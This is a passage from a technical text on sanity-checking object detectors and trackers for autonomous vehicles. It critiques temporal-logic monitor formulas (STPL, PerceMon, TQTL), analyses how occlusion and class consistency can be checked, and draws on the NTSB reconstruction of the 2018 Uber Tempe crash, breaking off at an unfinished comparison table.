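The formula has to use the weak version of "previous" here so that the first frame passes. Keeping ∃ and replacing "if ... then" with "and" would still catch jumps, but it would also report every new object, because a new object has no match in the previous frame. Formulas usually pair ∀ with ⇒ and ∃ with "and".

In the KITTI frames, the box numbered 3 moves horizontally from 522–632 to 877–972 between frames 0 and 1, then jumps back between frames 2 and 3. The old and new boxes don't overlap in either jump. The printed formula passes both times, while the corrected one fails. These jumps come from the numbering rather than the detector, as the previous section explained, but a working check should still report them.

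The corrected formula can still miss an identity switch because it measures overlap as a share of the current box's area, not as IoU. In frame 4, number 2 passes from the cyclist to the inner pedestrian, whose box lies entirely inside the cyclist's earlier box. The overlap is therefore 100%, although the IoU is only 0.43. A box that shrank to a tenth of its size inside its old outline would also get a perfect score.

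Hekmatnejad and colleagues pair the operators correctly in their own check, which requires 10% overlap, but their general template for conditions on "the same object later" combines ∃ with ⇒, as PerceMon's formula does. The English version of their overlap check covers cars, but the printed formula doesn't test an object's class. They report that the six frames satisfy it, which is true of the cars. However, object 3, a pedestrian, has no overlap between frames 0 and 1, so the formula as printed should fail.

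A correctly written formula can also pass because its precondition never holds. Another of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' conditions applies to pedestrians with confidence above 0.8. For the next second, the pedestrian's confidence must stay above 0.7 and its box must not overlap any other. The six frames pass because no pedestrian scores above 0.8, though one scores exactly 0.80 in frame 4. If the threshold were 0.79, the check would fail in the next frame, where that pedestrian's ID number belongs to a cyclist. It would still fail after re-linking, because the pedestrian's confidence in that frame is only 0.68. Their check for unexplained disappearances also passes on these frames without testing anything, because it exempts objects near the image border and they count every object in the sequence as near the border.

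Two precautions catch most of these mistakes. The monitor can count how often the precondition held and report the count next to the result, so that a pass with a count of zero stands out. The engineer can also corrupt a recording, for example by moving one box 300 pixels in a frame with several objects, and confirm that the check fails. That test would have exposed the mistake in the PerceMon formula.

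### Evaluating a recording

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' monitor splits a formula into its parts and fills in a table with a row for each part. It starts at the last frame and works backwards, because the value of "always A" depends only on the current frame and the value already computed for the next one:

always A at frame i = min(A at frame i, always A at frame i + 1)

The "always" row in the table of scores is filled in from right to left using this rule. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids rescanning all later frames for each frame. For true and false values instead of numbers, "min" becomes "and".

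A freeze operator makes evaluation slower. The limit 0.9 × P(id₁) depends on which frame the formula has stored, so the monitor makes a separate backward pass for each possible stored frame. For n frames, that is about n²/2 steps. The full upper bound on running time is proportional to:

Nᵛ × F × L × n² × K × c

N is the largest number of objects in a frame, v is the number of object variables the formula uses together, F is the number of freeze operators, and L is the length of the formula. K is the amount of computation an operation on regions takes, and c is the largest number of frames in any of the formula's time windows.

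The number of object variables affects running time most in crowded scenes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed a three-variable occlusion check on 25 frames of artificial data. It took 0.06 seconds with at most 5 objects per frame, 0.44 seconds with 10, 2.4 seconds with 20, and 20 seconds with 40. Each doubling increased the time between five- and eightfold, where the bound gives an eightfold increase.

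They also timed several conditions on Berkeley DeepDrive recordings with at most 20 to 24 objects per frame, using a laptop processor.

| Condition | Object variables | 25 frames | 200 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every object stays inside a fixed rectangle | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
| Some object moves right in the next frame | 2 | 0.13 s | 11.3 s |
| Every object keeps exactly the same box | 2 | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
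| The same, using spatial always and eventually | 1 | 0.006 s | 0.18 s |
| An object that vanishes was occluded | 3 | 2.2 s | 46.9 s |

The third and fourth rows express the same requirement. The slow version stores each box and compares it with every later one. The fast version requires the intersection of an object's boxes over time to equal their union, which is possible only if the boxes are identical. It needs no freeze operator and runs about 360 times faster.

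Because running time grows quadratically, checking a long recording in one piece is impractical. An hour of video at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames, 180 times as many as the longest test. At the same rate of growth, the check for an object moving right would take about four days. But this check compares only neighbouring frames, so the hour can be cut into 180 pieces that overlap by one frame without missing any comparison. Checking all the pieces would take about 34 minutes.

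The bound also applies only to formulas that don't use a variable inside the scope of a later freeze operator. A check on acceleration compares an object's position in three frames, so its formula has to store two of those frames at once and falls outside this group. Evaluating STPL formulas in general is PSPACE-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. An ordinary program can still compute a three-frame check easily by keeping the last three frames in memory.

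### Evaluating live video

A monitor on a moving vehicle can't start from the last frame, because frames are still arriving. PerceMon keeps a buffer of recent frames and discards the oldest as each new one arrives. It computes the buffer's size from the formula by counting the past frames (the history) and later frames (the horizon) needed to evaluate it.

The smoothness check uses only the current frame and the one before it, so its buffer holds two frames and its result is available immediately. The two-second confidence check needs later frames. At ten frames per second, its horizon is 20 frames, so a frame that passes gets its final result two seconds late. Rewriting the check to compare each new confidence with the values from the past two seconds removes the delay. An "always" with no time limit has no finite horizon, so a live monitor has to evaluate the formula inside it frame by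 frame and log the failures.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon on two scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other, a partly hidden pedestrian steps into the road. They added other vehicles to increase the number of objects and measured the average computing time per frame for the smoothness check and for a check that confident detections also existed in the previous frame.

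| Average number of objects | Existence in previous frame | Smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.0073 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

Even the longest time is under 1% of the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames per second. Both formulas have two object variables, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by about four, but going from 5 to 10 objects multiplied it by 39 for the existence check and by 27 for the smoothness check. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the time for the smoothness check kept growing 27-fold with each doubling, 40 objects would take nearly half a second per frame, whereas fourfold growth would give about 10 milliseconds. It would therefore be worth timing such a monitor on crowded scenes before running it in city traffic. The experiment measured only speed, not how many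 detector errors the checks found.

### Ordinary code and pattern matching

Many checks don't need a special language. The smoothness check takes four lines of Python-like code:

```
for obj in frame[t].values():
    old = frame[t-1].get(obj.id)
    if old is not None and shared_area(obj, old) < 0.3 * obj.area:
        report(t, obj.id)
```

The 2020 work on model assertions writes checks as ordinary code. The code looks up the matching object directly, which avoids quantifier mistakes and takes one lookup per object instead of a comparison of every pair. This is probably the best choice for a check on neighbouring frames. A formula is better when the timing is complicated, because the monitor determines what to buffer and the order of evaluation. A formula also has a precise meaning independent of any code, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that carmakers and their suppliers could use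 such formulas as shared requirements.

Another option is to describe the suspicious event as a pattern and search for it, much as a text editor searches for a pattern of letters. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called STREM that does this. A pattern joins conditions on single frames with the usual operators for sequence, choice and repetition. STREM turns the pattern into an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows, and follows an arrow when a frame meets that arrow's condition. One frame can meet several conditions at once, so STREM keeps track of all the states the automaton could be in.

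One of Anderson and colleagues' patterns finds stretches in which a pedestrian's box overlaps a cyclist's, where a detector might confuse the two classes. It matched 62 times in one camera's labelled data from the Woven Planet driving dataset. A three-stage pattern, in which a car overlaps a pedestrian, then a pedestrian is clear of cars, then a car overlaps a pedestrian again, matched 336 times. The time needed to search a recording grows in proportion to the number of frames instead of its square, and they report finding over 20,000 matches within 296 milliseconds. For live video, STREM searches backwards from each new frame. A pattern that allows unlimited repetition could take the search back to the start of the video, so they recommend setting a maximum length.

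The 2024 version is fast, but it cannot follow one object from frame to frame. A pattern that requires a pedestrian in each of six consecutive frames matches the whole KITTI sequence, even though two of the pedestrians each go missing for two frames. Such a pattern can't find a track that breaks off while similar objects remain in view. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose using the pattern search to pick out interesting stretches of a large dataset and running STPL only on those. This works as long as the pattern doesn't exclude the errors that the formula should find.

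Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction in *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* by adding "there exists" and "for every" over objects that persist across frames, so a pattern can require the same car in two successive frames. They used the new version to generate over 27,000 training examples for a small language model, which learned to read a list of detections and name the frames that match a query in plain English. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 48.5% to 87.5%, slightly above the 84.8% of GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025.

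However, the trained model identified exactly the right frames for only 53% of queries about the same object or all objects over time. Most sanity checks are of this kind, and a conventional monitor evaluates them exactly. Language models may be more useful for drafting formulas from English sentences. Hekmatnejad and colleagues expect this use, but warn that the translations won't always be correct and that users will need tools to verify them.

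## Checking that objects do not vanish or appear from nowhere

Object permanence is the principle that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires driving software to keep representing every road user its sensors have observed, even when no sensor can currently detect that road user. A detector that processes each image separately can't meet this requirement because it has no memory. A weaker condition suits its output. If an object is inside the image, is big enough to detect and has nothing in front of it in one frame, it should also have a detection in the frames before and after.

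### Gaps, endings and beginnings

Tracks can break this condition in three ways.

| Failure | What the detections show | Possible detector error | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | The object is missing for some frames, then returns | The detector missed it | Something passed in front of it |
| Ending in open view | The object disappears and never returns | The detector lost it for good | It went behind something or became too small |
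| Start in open view | The first detection is far from the image borders | The detector found a real object late, or reported a phantom (a box with no object in it) | The object came out from behind something |

If the tracker doesn't reconnect an object after a gap in detections, it records one track ending and another starting. Before counting these as two failures, the program should check whether a new track starts soon after the old one ends, and close to where it ended. The checks also need the raw detections, because many trackers fill gaps, which hides missed detections.

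In a recording, the program can easily find gaps by listing the frames without a detection between an object's first and last appearance. A live monitor can't distinguish a gap from the end of a track until the object returns. Until then, it can only report that the object is missing and for how long.

### Requiring every object to persist

The simplest check is Requirement 5 from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, which requires each object in a frame to exist in the next two frames, as long as those frames fall within one second. In the re-linked KITTI sequence, this check finds four disappearances: the inner pedestrian after frame 0, and the cyclist, the right-hand pedestrian and the extra car on top of that pedestrian after frame 3.

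The printed formula is narrower than the English sentence (F − x is the number of frames since frame x):

□ ∀id₁@x. ((weak previous ∀id₃. id₁ ≠ id₃) ⇒ □ ((τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃id₂. id₁ = id₂))

The "weak previous" part limits the check to objects that were absent from the previous frame, so the formula tests only whether a new object lasts through its first three frames. It finds the inner pedestrian and the extra car but misses the cyclist and the right-hand pedestrian, who had both been in view for longer. Deleting that part would make the formula match the English meaning, though the formula as written is a reasonable test for phantoms, which often last only a frame or two.

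Even in its full form, this check produces many false alarms because it flags every object that leaves the image, passes behind a truck or shrinks into the distance.

### Confidence and image borders

PerceMon's check for consistent detections removes some of these false alarms. Balakrishnan and colleagues apply it only to objects that have high confidence and are away from the image borders:

∀id₁@f. ((P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ id₁ is away from the borders) ⇒ previous ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7))

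An object with confidence above 0.8 must have been detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The first threshold excludes faint objects that the detector finds only now and then. The second is lower so that a small change in confidence doesn't cause a violation. An object that scores 0.75 and then 0.81 passes, but one that scores 0.65 and then 0.85 fails, even though the detector found it both times. The monitor should therefore record whether the earlier detection was missing or only weak.

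This formula looks backward, so it catches objects that first appear in open view or return after a gap, but misses objects that vanish for good. Replacing "previous" with "next" gives a forward version that catches objects when they vanish, whether or not they return. Both versions are worth running on a recording. Balakrishnan and colleagues justify the border condition by pointing to objects that leave the camera's view. That reason applies to the forward version, whereas the condition in the backward version excuses objects that enter the view.

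The thresholds have to suit the detector. In the KITTI sequence, only the car on the left scores above 0.8, so the check tests nothing else. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5, and ignoring the borders, it would catch the inner pedestrian's return in frame 3 and the cyclist's return in frame 5. It would still ignore the extra car, whose confidence is 0.58. Lower thresholds include more low-confidence objects, which are probably the ones the detector misses most often, but they also bring back some of the false alarms.

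The border condition can allow an object to vanish even when it was too far from the border to have left the image. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count every object in this sequence as near a border, and they take the image to be 1,100 pixels wide. The right-hand pedestrian's last box runs from 938 to 998. To leave the image completely by the next frame, the pedestrian would have to move 162 pixels, but the left edge of the box had never moved more than 34 pixels in one frame.

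The cyclist's box extends 380 pixels down an image that is about 375 pixels tall, so any margin at the bottom exempts it from the check. A margin on all four sides therefore exempts some of the nearest road users, because objects close to the camera often reach the bottom of the image. A better check would predict the object's next box from its recent movement and exempt the object only if most of that box lies outside the image.

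Neither condition deals directly with size. A car that drives away eventually becomes too small to detect, often in the middle of the image. The detector's confidence may fall below the threshold first, but a minimum box height is a more direct way to exclude the car.

### Excusing hidden objects

Occlusion probably explains most missing pedestrians in a crowd. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) scores misses of occluded objects separately from misses of visible ones. On one MOT17 street video, one tracker had 11,261 misses, about 9,062 of them occluded and 2,199 visible. These figures count every missed position, including those of people the tracker never found, so they don't translate directly into gaps in tracks. They do suggest that a check without an exception for occlusion would mostly flag people walking behind other people.

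Under Requirement 15 in Hekmatnejad and colleagues' work, an object detected with high confidence away from the borders may disappear in the next frame only if another object hides it. The formula accepts this explanation if the two objects' boxes intersect in the current frame, or if the other object's box in the next frame intersects the vanished object's current box. The second case covers a fast vehicle that moves in front of the object between two frames.

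They also give a version that allows the disappearance if the centres of the two boxes are within a fixed distance of each other. It took 34 seconds on 200 frames instead of 47, but they consider it less realistic. A bus and a pedestrian can overlap even when their centres are far apart, and two distant pedestrians can have close centres without overlapping.

But intersection is a weak test of occlusion because it does not show which object is in front or how much of the other it covers. In the KITTI sequence, all four disappearances would pass as occlusions under this test, even without the conditions on confidence and borders. The right-hand pedestrian's box intersects the extra car's box in frame 3, so one detector error would mask another. The cyclist's box intersects the inner pedestrian's box, which is too small to hide a cyclist.

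A stricter exception could require the other box to still exist in the frame where the object is missing, to cover at least half of the object's last box, and to belong to the nearer object. On flat ground, the object whose box reaches lower in the image is usually nearer to the camera. The table compares this exception with the original one.

| Disappearance | Found by Requirement 5 as printed | Excused by any intersecting box | Excused by the stricter exception |
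| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner pedestrian, frames 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclist, frame 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Right-hand pedestrian, from frame 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Extra car, from frame 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

In frame 4, the inner pedestrian's box covers only 43% of the cyclist's last box and its lower edge is 24 pixels higher, so occlusion by that pedestrian can't explain why the cyclist's box is missing. No box remains near the right-hand pedestrian or the extra car. In frame 1, the cyclist's box covers the inner pedestrian completely, but its lower edge is only 6 pixels below the pedestrian's. Boxes in this sequence jitter by more than that, so it isn't certain which of the two was in front.

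*Occlusion-Aware SORT* (2026) estimates occlusion from the relative positions of objects. Adding this estimate to several existing trackers improved their results, including on video with strong camera movement. A check for vanishing objects could use the same estimate to avoid flagging objects that are probably hidden behind others.

The check can recognize an occlusion only if the detector reports the object in front. If a pedestrian walks behind a tree, wall or parked trailer that the detector does not report, the check reports a violation. A map of fixed obstacles would help with a stationary camera. On a moving vehicle, a depth estimate or a network that labels every pixel could show whether something nearer now covers the place where the object was, but errors in the depth estimate or the labels would also cause violations.

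*Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* includes six consecutive frames in which pedestrians' boxes disappear, partly because of occlusion. It claims that monitors built with PerceMon can predict such occlusions but gives no measurements. Two boxes moving toward each other would be a natural warning sign, but detectors differ in whether they then lose one of the people.

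### Objects that appear from nowhere

Cars approaching from straight ahead should have their own check because they can't enter through the side of the image. They should first appear small and far away. Under Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Requirement 17, a car driving toward the ego vehicle (the vehicle that carries the sensors) must have existed in the previous frame.

They tried the check on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras and with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. In one labelled frame, a car is visible in the camera image but has no laser points on it and no label. In the next frame it has both, so the check correctly flags its sudden appearance as an error. The labels here were made with the help of lidar. A camera-based detector would miss objects for a different reason, but the check would work the same way.

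The printed formula requires any car within a certain part of the road ahead to have been farther away in the previous frame, whether or not the car is approaching. A car that is pulling away from the ego vehicle was closer in the previous frame, so it violates the formula even if the detector found it in every frame. The check should either cover only cars whose estimated direction of travel is toward the ego vehicle or drop the comparison of distances.

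Some late appearances are also legitimate, such as when a car turns out of a side road or comes over the top of a hill. They become more likely as the time between frames grows. nuScenes has labels every half second, and a car approaching at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time.

When a track starts in open view, the check can't distinguish a real object detected late from a false detection. How long the track lasts gives some evidence. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) accepts a track only after five matches and at least half a second, and drops an unconfirmed track after 0.2 seconds without a match. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) deletes an unconfirmed track at the first miss. Both rules assume that real objects produce longer-lasting tracks than false detections do.

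This assumption helps sort violations but has exceptions in both directions. A child running between two parked vans may be visible for only three frames, and a reflection in a shop window can last for several seconds. For a track that lasts, the engineer can extend its movement backward and check whether the object was already visible in earlier frames, which would mean the detection was late.

A new track can also start on top of an old one, as the extra car does, often because the detector drew two boxes around the same object. When Yang and colleagues stopped their tracker from starting tracks in such places, HOTA rose from 65.1 to 67.0 on MOT17 and from 55.7 to 57.6 on DanceTrack, which is indirect evidence that duplicate boxes are common enough to matter. A check can report duplicates separately from phantoms in empty space because they need a different fix, which may be only a stricter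 rule for merging overlapping boxes.

### Occlusion labels in KITTI

The most extensive published test of Requirement 15 used human labels instead of a detector's output. KITTI's annotators recorded how occluded each object was, with labels such as "partly occluded" and "largely occluded". Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the 21 labelled sequences of the tracking benchmark for "largely occluded" labels that did not fit the boxes around them, and found inconsistencies in 17.

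The monitor took less than two seconds to report frames 11, 15 and 261 of sequence 0008, which has 390 images. In each case, a car labelled "partly occluded" in one frame becomes "largely occluded" in the next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues do not explain exactly how they adapted the formula to these labels. Presumably a "largely occluded" object counted as having disappeared, so the check required another labelled object that could be hiding it.

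The audit shows that a short formula can quickly find suspicious labels in a dataset that researchers have used for years. The figure of 17 out of 21 sequences sounds worse than it is, because a single inconsistent label is enough to count a whole sequence. In sequence 0008, the violations affect only three of 390 frames (fewer than 1%), and reviewing those three takes much less time than reviewing them all.

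It's less clear how many of the reported labels are wrong. An unlabeled tree or building can hide most of a car, and then the occlusion label is correct even though no other box explains it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show pictures of the three cases from sequence 0008, but they don't report the total number of violations, any independent review of them, or how many wrong labels the check missed.

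The audit gives no evidence about how well the check works on detectors. Human labels normally follow an object through every frame, with a consistent identity number and no confidence score. A detector's output flickers, contains phantom objects, and relies on a tracker for identity numbers. All of these can cause violations that don't occur in labels, and they can also hide real errors, as the extra car did in the six-frame example. To measure the check's accuracy, someone would have to run it on a detector's output and review the violations by hand.

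### Objects that stay hidden

The checks so far only allow for an object's disappearance. They do not specify what the software should report while a truck hides a pedestrian for five seconds. This situation is common. Papais and colleagues found that, at any moment, about 30% of the road users in nuScenes are unobservable, meaning no laser or radar points fall on them.

Trackers differ in how long they keep the track of a hidden object. The night-time highway tracker described above drops a confirmed track after half a second without a match. *Easy-Poly* (2025), a 3D tracker for driving scenes, keeps tracks longer so that fewer end too early. The right limit depends on how quickly the predicted position becomes useless. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second stops behind a van, a prediction that assumes constant speed is wrong by 1.4 metres after one second and by 7 metres after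 five. If a car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the error is 1.5 metres after one second and 13.5 metres after three.

*Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) deals with this drift by storing the projected path of each hidden object. When a new track appears, the system compares it with the stored paths as well as with the last predicted position. A sanity check can similarly expand the region where an object may reappear the longer it stays hidden, and report a violation only if nothing appears there after the obstacle has moved away. But a pedestrian may have walked into a shop while hidden, so a violation after a long occlusion is weak evidence of an error.

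In recent experiments, networks with memory differed widely in how long they retained information about hidden objects. *iSEE* (2026) compares several methods on computer-generated scenes with 195 occlusions. The score for locating hidden objects falls by almost half between the shortest and longest occlusions for one method, Loci-Looped, but by less than 3 points for iSEE and another method. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tests models that learn to predict missing parts of a video. Within 0.3 seconds of a moving object being hidden, the internal representation in one of these models, V-JEPA 2, indicated that the object was absent. Further training with different masks extended this time to between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds on artificial scenes. Processing video therefore doesn't guarantee that a network retains information about earlier frames, and what it learns to retain depends on its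 training.

Driving datasets can train networks to drop objects that the sensors no longer detect. The standard nuScenes labels leave out objects without laser or radar points, and the standard evaluation counts a box around such an object as a false detection. Papais and colleagues filled in the missing labels by interpolating between an object's visible positions, or by extending its path for a short time when it left the sensors' range. This increased the number of boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million, or by about 43%. They describe the increase as 30%, which is the new boxes' share of the enlarged total.

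Their network, BeyondSight, carries each object forward from the previous frame without using the new image, then combines the result with what the image shows. Its mAP on unobservable objects was 0.249, against 0 for the network it builds on. On visible objects, mAP barely changed, from 0.415 to 0.421. The gain on unobservable objects required both the new labels and the memory. The network with memory still scored 0 with the standard labels, and the old network scored only 0.021 with the new ones.

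Papais and colleagues also tested 600 situations in which a hidden road user's path came close to the ego vehicle's planned path. The rate of planned collisions fell from 0.163% to 0.08%. The test compared plans with recorded drives, so no vehicle followed the plans. The labels for hidden objects are also partly estimates, and they assume fairly continuous motion. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that the network can keep an object that is no longer there, and that the labels may miss a sudden stop or turn behind an obstacle.

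BeyondSight's evaluation therefore counts a box around an unseen car as correct, while the standard evaluation counts it as an error. The same conflict arises with Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Requirement 18, which requires a detected car beside the ego vehicle to contain laser points unless something hides it. They introduce the requirement as a way to find boxes around unseen cars and treat such boxes as wrong, though they grant that a system that tracks objects may be right to produce them. But the requirement makes an exception for hidden cars, and their own example of an unseen car satisfies the formula.

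The software can resolve the conflict by marking each box as seen or remembered. BeyondSight already predicts whether each object is observable. A seen box needs support in the current image, so a box marked as seen around a completely hidden car is an error. A remembered box needs an earlier track and something that could be hiding the object, and it should expire once the predicted position becomes too uncertain. If that position comes into full view and the detector finds nothing there, the software should drop the box soon afterwards.

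Where camera views overlap, a second camera can sometimes confirm the box a tracker keeps for a hidden object. The system in *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* keeps updating an object that is hidden from one camera as long as another camera can see it. An engineer can compare the first camera's prediction with the second camera's detections to test the tracker's memory during an occlusion without human labels.

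## Checking that an object keeps its class

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until then, but it kept changing her class. A check for vanishing objects would have found nothing wrong, because the software never stopped tracking her.

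### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data. Uber's software combined lidar, radar and camera measurements and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). The first class in the table came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
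| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
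| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the class then held for a moment, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its lane. Both predictions were wrong because the woman was walking across the lanes, and the discarded positions could have corrected them.

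The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software delayed braking for one second to give the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the crash as a reason to require consistent classes, but a consistent class might not have prevented it. If the software had classed the woman as a vehicle throughout, it might still have predicted that she would follow the lane. The NTSB also points out that the software couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber later added that goal and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash,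 the newer software classed the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested several changes together, so it doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed.

Some press accounts give a different sequence of classes. KQED, a public broadcaster, relied on the preliminary investigation and reported that the software classed her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The final report puts "vehicle" first and adds that the class switched repeatedly. It also replaces the early figures of about 6 and 1.3 seconds with 5.6 and 1.2. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication that covered the final report, lists "pedestrian" among the alternating classes, but the software never classed her as a pedestrian.

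The same article and one passage of the final report attribute this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. But elsewhere NTSB says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross there. That limitation explains the wrong path predictions better than it explains the wrong classes.

### Forbidding any change of class

Hekmatnejad and colleagues state a strict requirement: a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until the object disappears. Detectors normally attach a class to every box, so the first half holds immediately. With C(id) for an object's class, the second half is:

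□ ∀id₁@x. □ ∀id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ⇒ C(id₂) = C(id₁))

The formula compares each detection with every later detection of the same object, so it catches an object that is labelled a car before it passes behind a truck and a bus afterwards. Comparing only neighbouring frames would be faster but would miss this change, because the object has no detections while it is hidden.

In the six-frame KITTI sequence, the detector labels the cyclist a pedestrian in frame 2 and a cyclist again in frame 3, so the check fails. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count the first change as a violation because the object already had a class in frame 0. An engineer could also read the requirement's "within one second" as time for the class to settle. Under that reading, the sequence could not violate the requirement because it lasts only 0.2 seconds.

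A settling period makes sense for distant objects, which cover few pixels when the detector first finds them, but it delays the result. On the Tempe data, the track would have failed the strict check 5.2 seconds before impact, and a version with a one-second settling period at 4.2 seconds. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or no later than 2.1 seconds before impact. The track would have failed both versions before then.

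That doesn't show that the check would have prevented the crash. The monitor would have had to link the detections even when their class changed, and nobody has reported how often it would have flagged harmless objects along the route. A camera alone would have given less warning, since the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact.

### The cyclist formula and its relaxed version

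The TQTL condition from the first section, under which a confidently detected cyclist must remain a cyclist for the next five frames, covers a shorter time. TQTL names the frame in each term, so C(y, id₁) is the class of object id₁ in frame y:

□ ∀id₁@x. ((C(x, id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id₁) > 0.7) ⇒ □ y. ((x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) ⇒ (C(y, id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id₁) > 0.6)))

The relaxed version replaces the last bracket with a choice:

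(C(y, id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id₁) > 0.6) ∨ ∃id₂@y. (C(y, id₂) = pedestrian ∧ dist(x, y, id₁, id₂) < 40 ∧ P(y, id₂) > 0.6)

Here dist is the distance in pixels between the centre of the cyclist's box in frame x and the centre of the pedestrian's box in frame y. The pedestrian may have any identity number, so this version allows a change of number as well as a change of class.

The relaxed version still catches a cyclist that the detector starts calling a car. It also catches a cyclist that vanishes with no pedestrian nearby, because a missing object has no class and no confidence. But it accepts a cyclist whose label changes to pedestrian and stays that way. After the change, the object no longer meets the formula's precondition, so the monitor stops testing it. Neither version covers a pedestrian whose label changes to cyclist.

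The relaxed formula can also miss an error when a second person is nearby. In frame 4 of the KITTI sequence, the detector misses the cyclist but detects the pedestrian whose box lies inside the cyclist's previous box. If the centres of those two boxes are within 40 pixels of each other, the formula accepts the pedestrian in place of the missing cyclist.

The fixed limit of 40 pixels treats near and distant objects differently. The centre of the right-hand pedestrian's box moves about 60 pixels between frames 0 and 3. If a cyclist moved that fast across the image and the detector labelled it a pedestrian in frame 3, the relaxed check would fail. The check could pass if the detector made the same error on a more distant cyclist moving at the same real speed. Measuring the distance from the cyclist's predicted position or scaling the limit to the width of the box would reduce this difference.

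Both versions fail on the KITTI sequence because of the cyclist's confidence, not its class. The confidence drops from 0.75 in frame 0 to 0.57 in frame 1, and no pedestrian is close enough to satisfy the alternative. The monitor should therefore report which part of the formula failed, or an engineer could mistake a weak detection for a misclassification.

*Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* introduces the relaxed version with an example recording that satisfies it. A pass on one recording is a weak reason to relax the condition. A better reason would be that the rest of the vehicle's software treats the two classes alike. Uber's software treated them differently, giving bicycles in a lane the goal of following that lane but giving pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal.

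### Other ways to relax the check

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring that an object have the correct class in at least four of every five frames. Identifying the correct class requires labels, but a monitor without them can instead require that the same class appear in at least four of the five frames.

This rule tolerates a single wrong frame. It still catches a lasting change if the five-frame window moves forward one frame at a time, because two windows will then contain three frames of one class and two of the other. If the monitor cuts the recording into separate blocks of five, it misses a change that falls exactly between two blocks.

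The engineer must also decide how to handle missing detections. After re-linking, the KITTI cyclist's classes are cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, missing, cyclist. Each five-frame window contains only three cyclist labels, so the check fails. If the monitor skips the missing frame and counts five detections, four of them are cyclists and the check passes. Skipping gaps is reasonable when a separate check covers missing objects.

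A detector that misclassifies an object in every fifth frame never breaks the rule. At ten frames per second, that is two wrong frames and four changes of class each second. Software that averages classes over time would be barely affected, but software like Uber's would discard the object's earlier positions four times a second. The acceptable rate of change therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the class.

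A check can also limit how fast confidence may fall. The check from the section on formulas, which requires at least 90% of the earlier confidence, fails on the KITTI cyclist in frame 1, one frame before the class changes. This may be a coincidence, but a drop in confidence could plausibly precede a change of class when two classes have similar scores. In frame 2, where the class is wrong, the confidence is back up to at least 0.64, so a check that compared only frames 1 and 2 would pass. Confidence limits are therefore more useful as an addition to a class check than as a replacement.

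The last option is to merge classes before checking. If cyclists and pedestrians both count as "vulnerable road user", the cyclist in the KITTI sequence no longer changes class. Merging works well for classes that the rest of the system treats alike, perhaps vans and trucks. It would not have hidden the problem in Tempe, where the classes were vehicle, bicycle and other.

The table compares these options. Its last two columns assume a cyclist whose confidence stays high and whose box stays within 40 pixels of its starting point.

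| Check | KITTI cyclist | Pedestrian for one frame | Pedestrian from then on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
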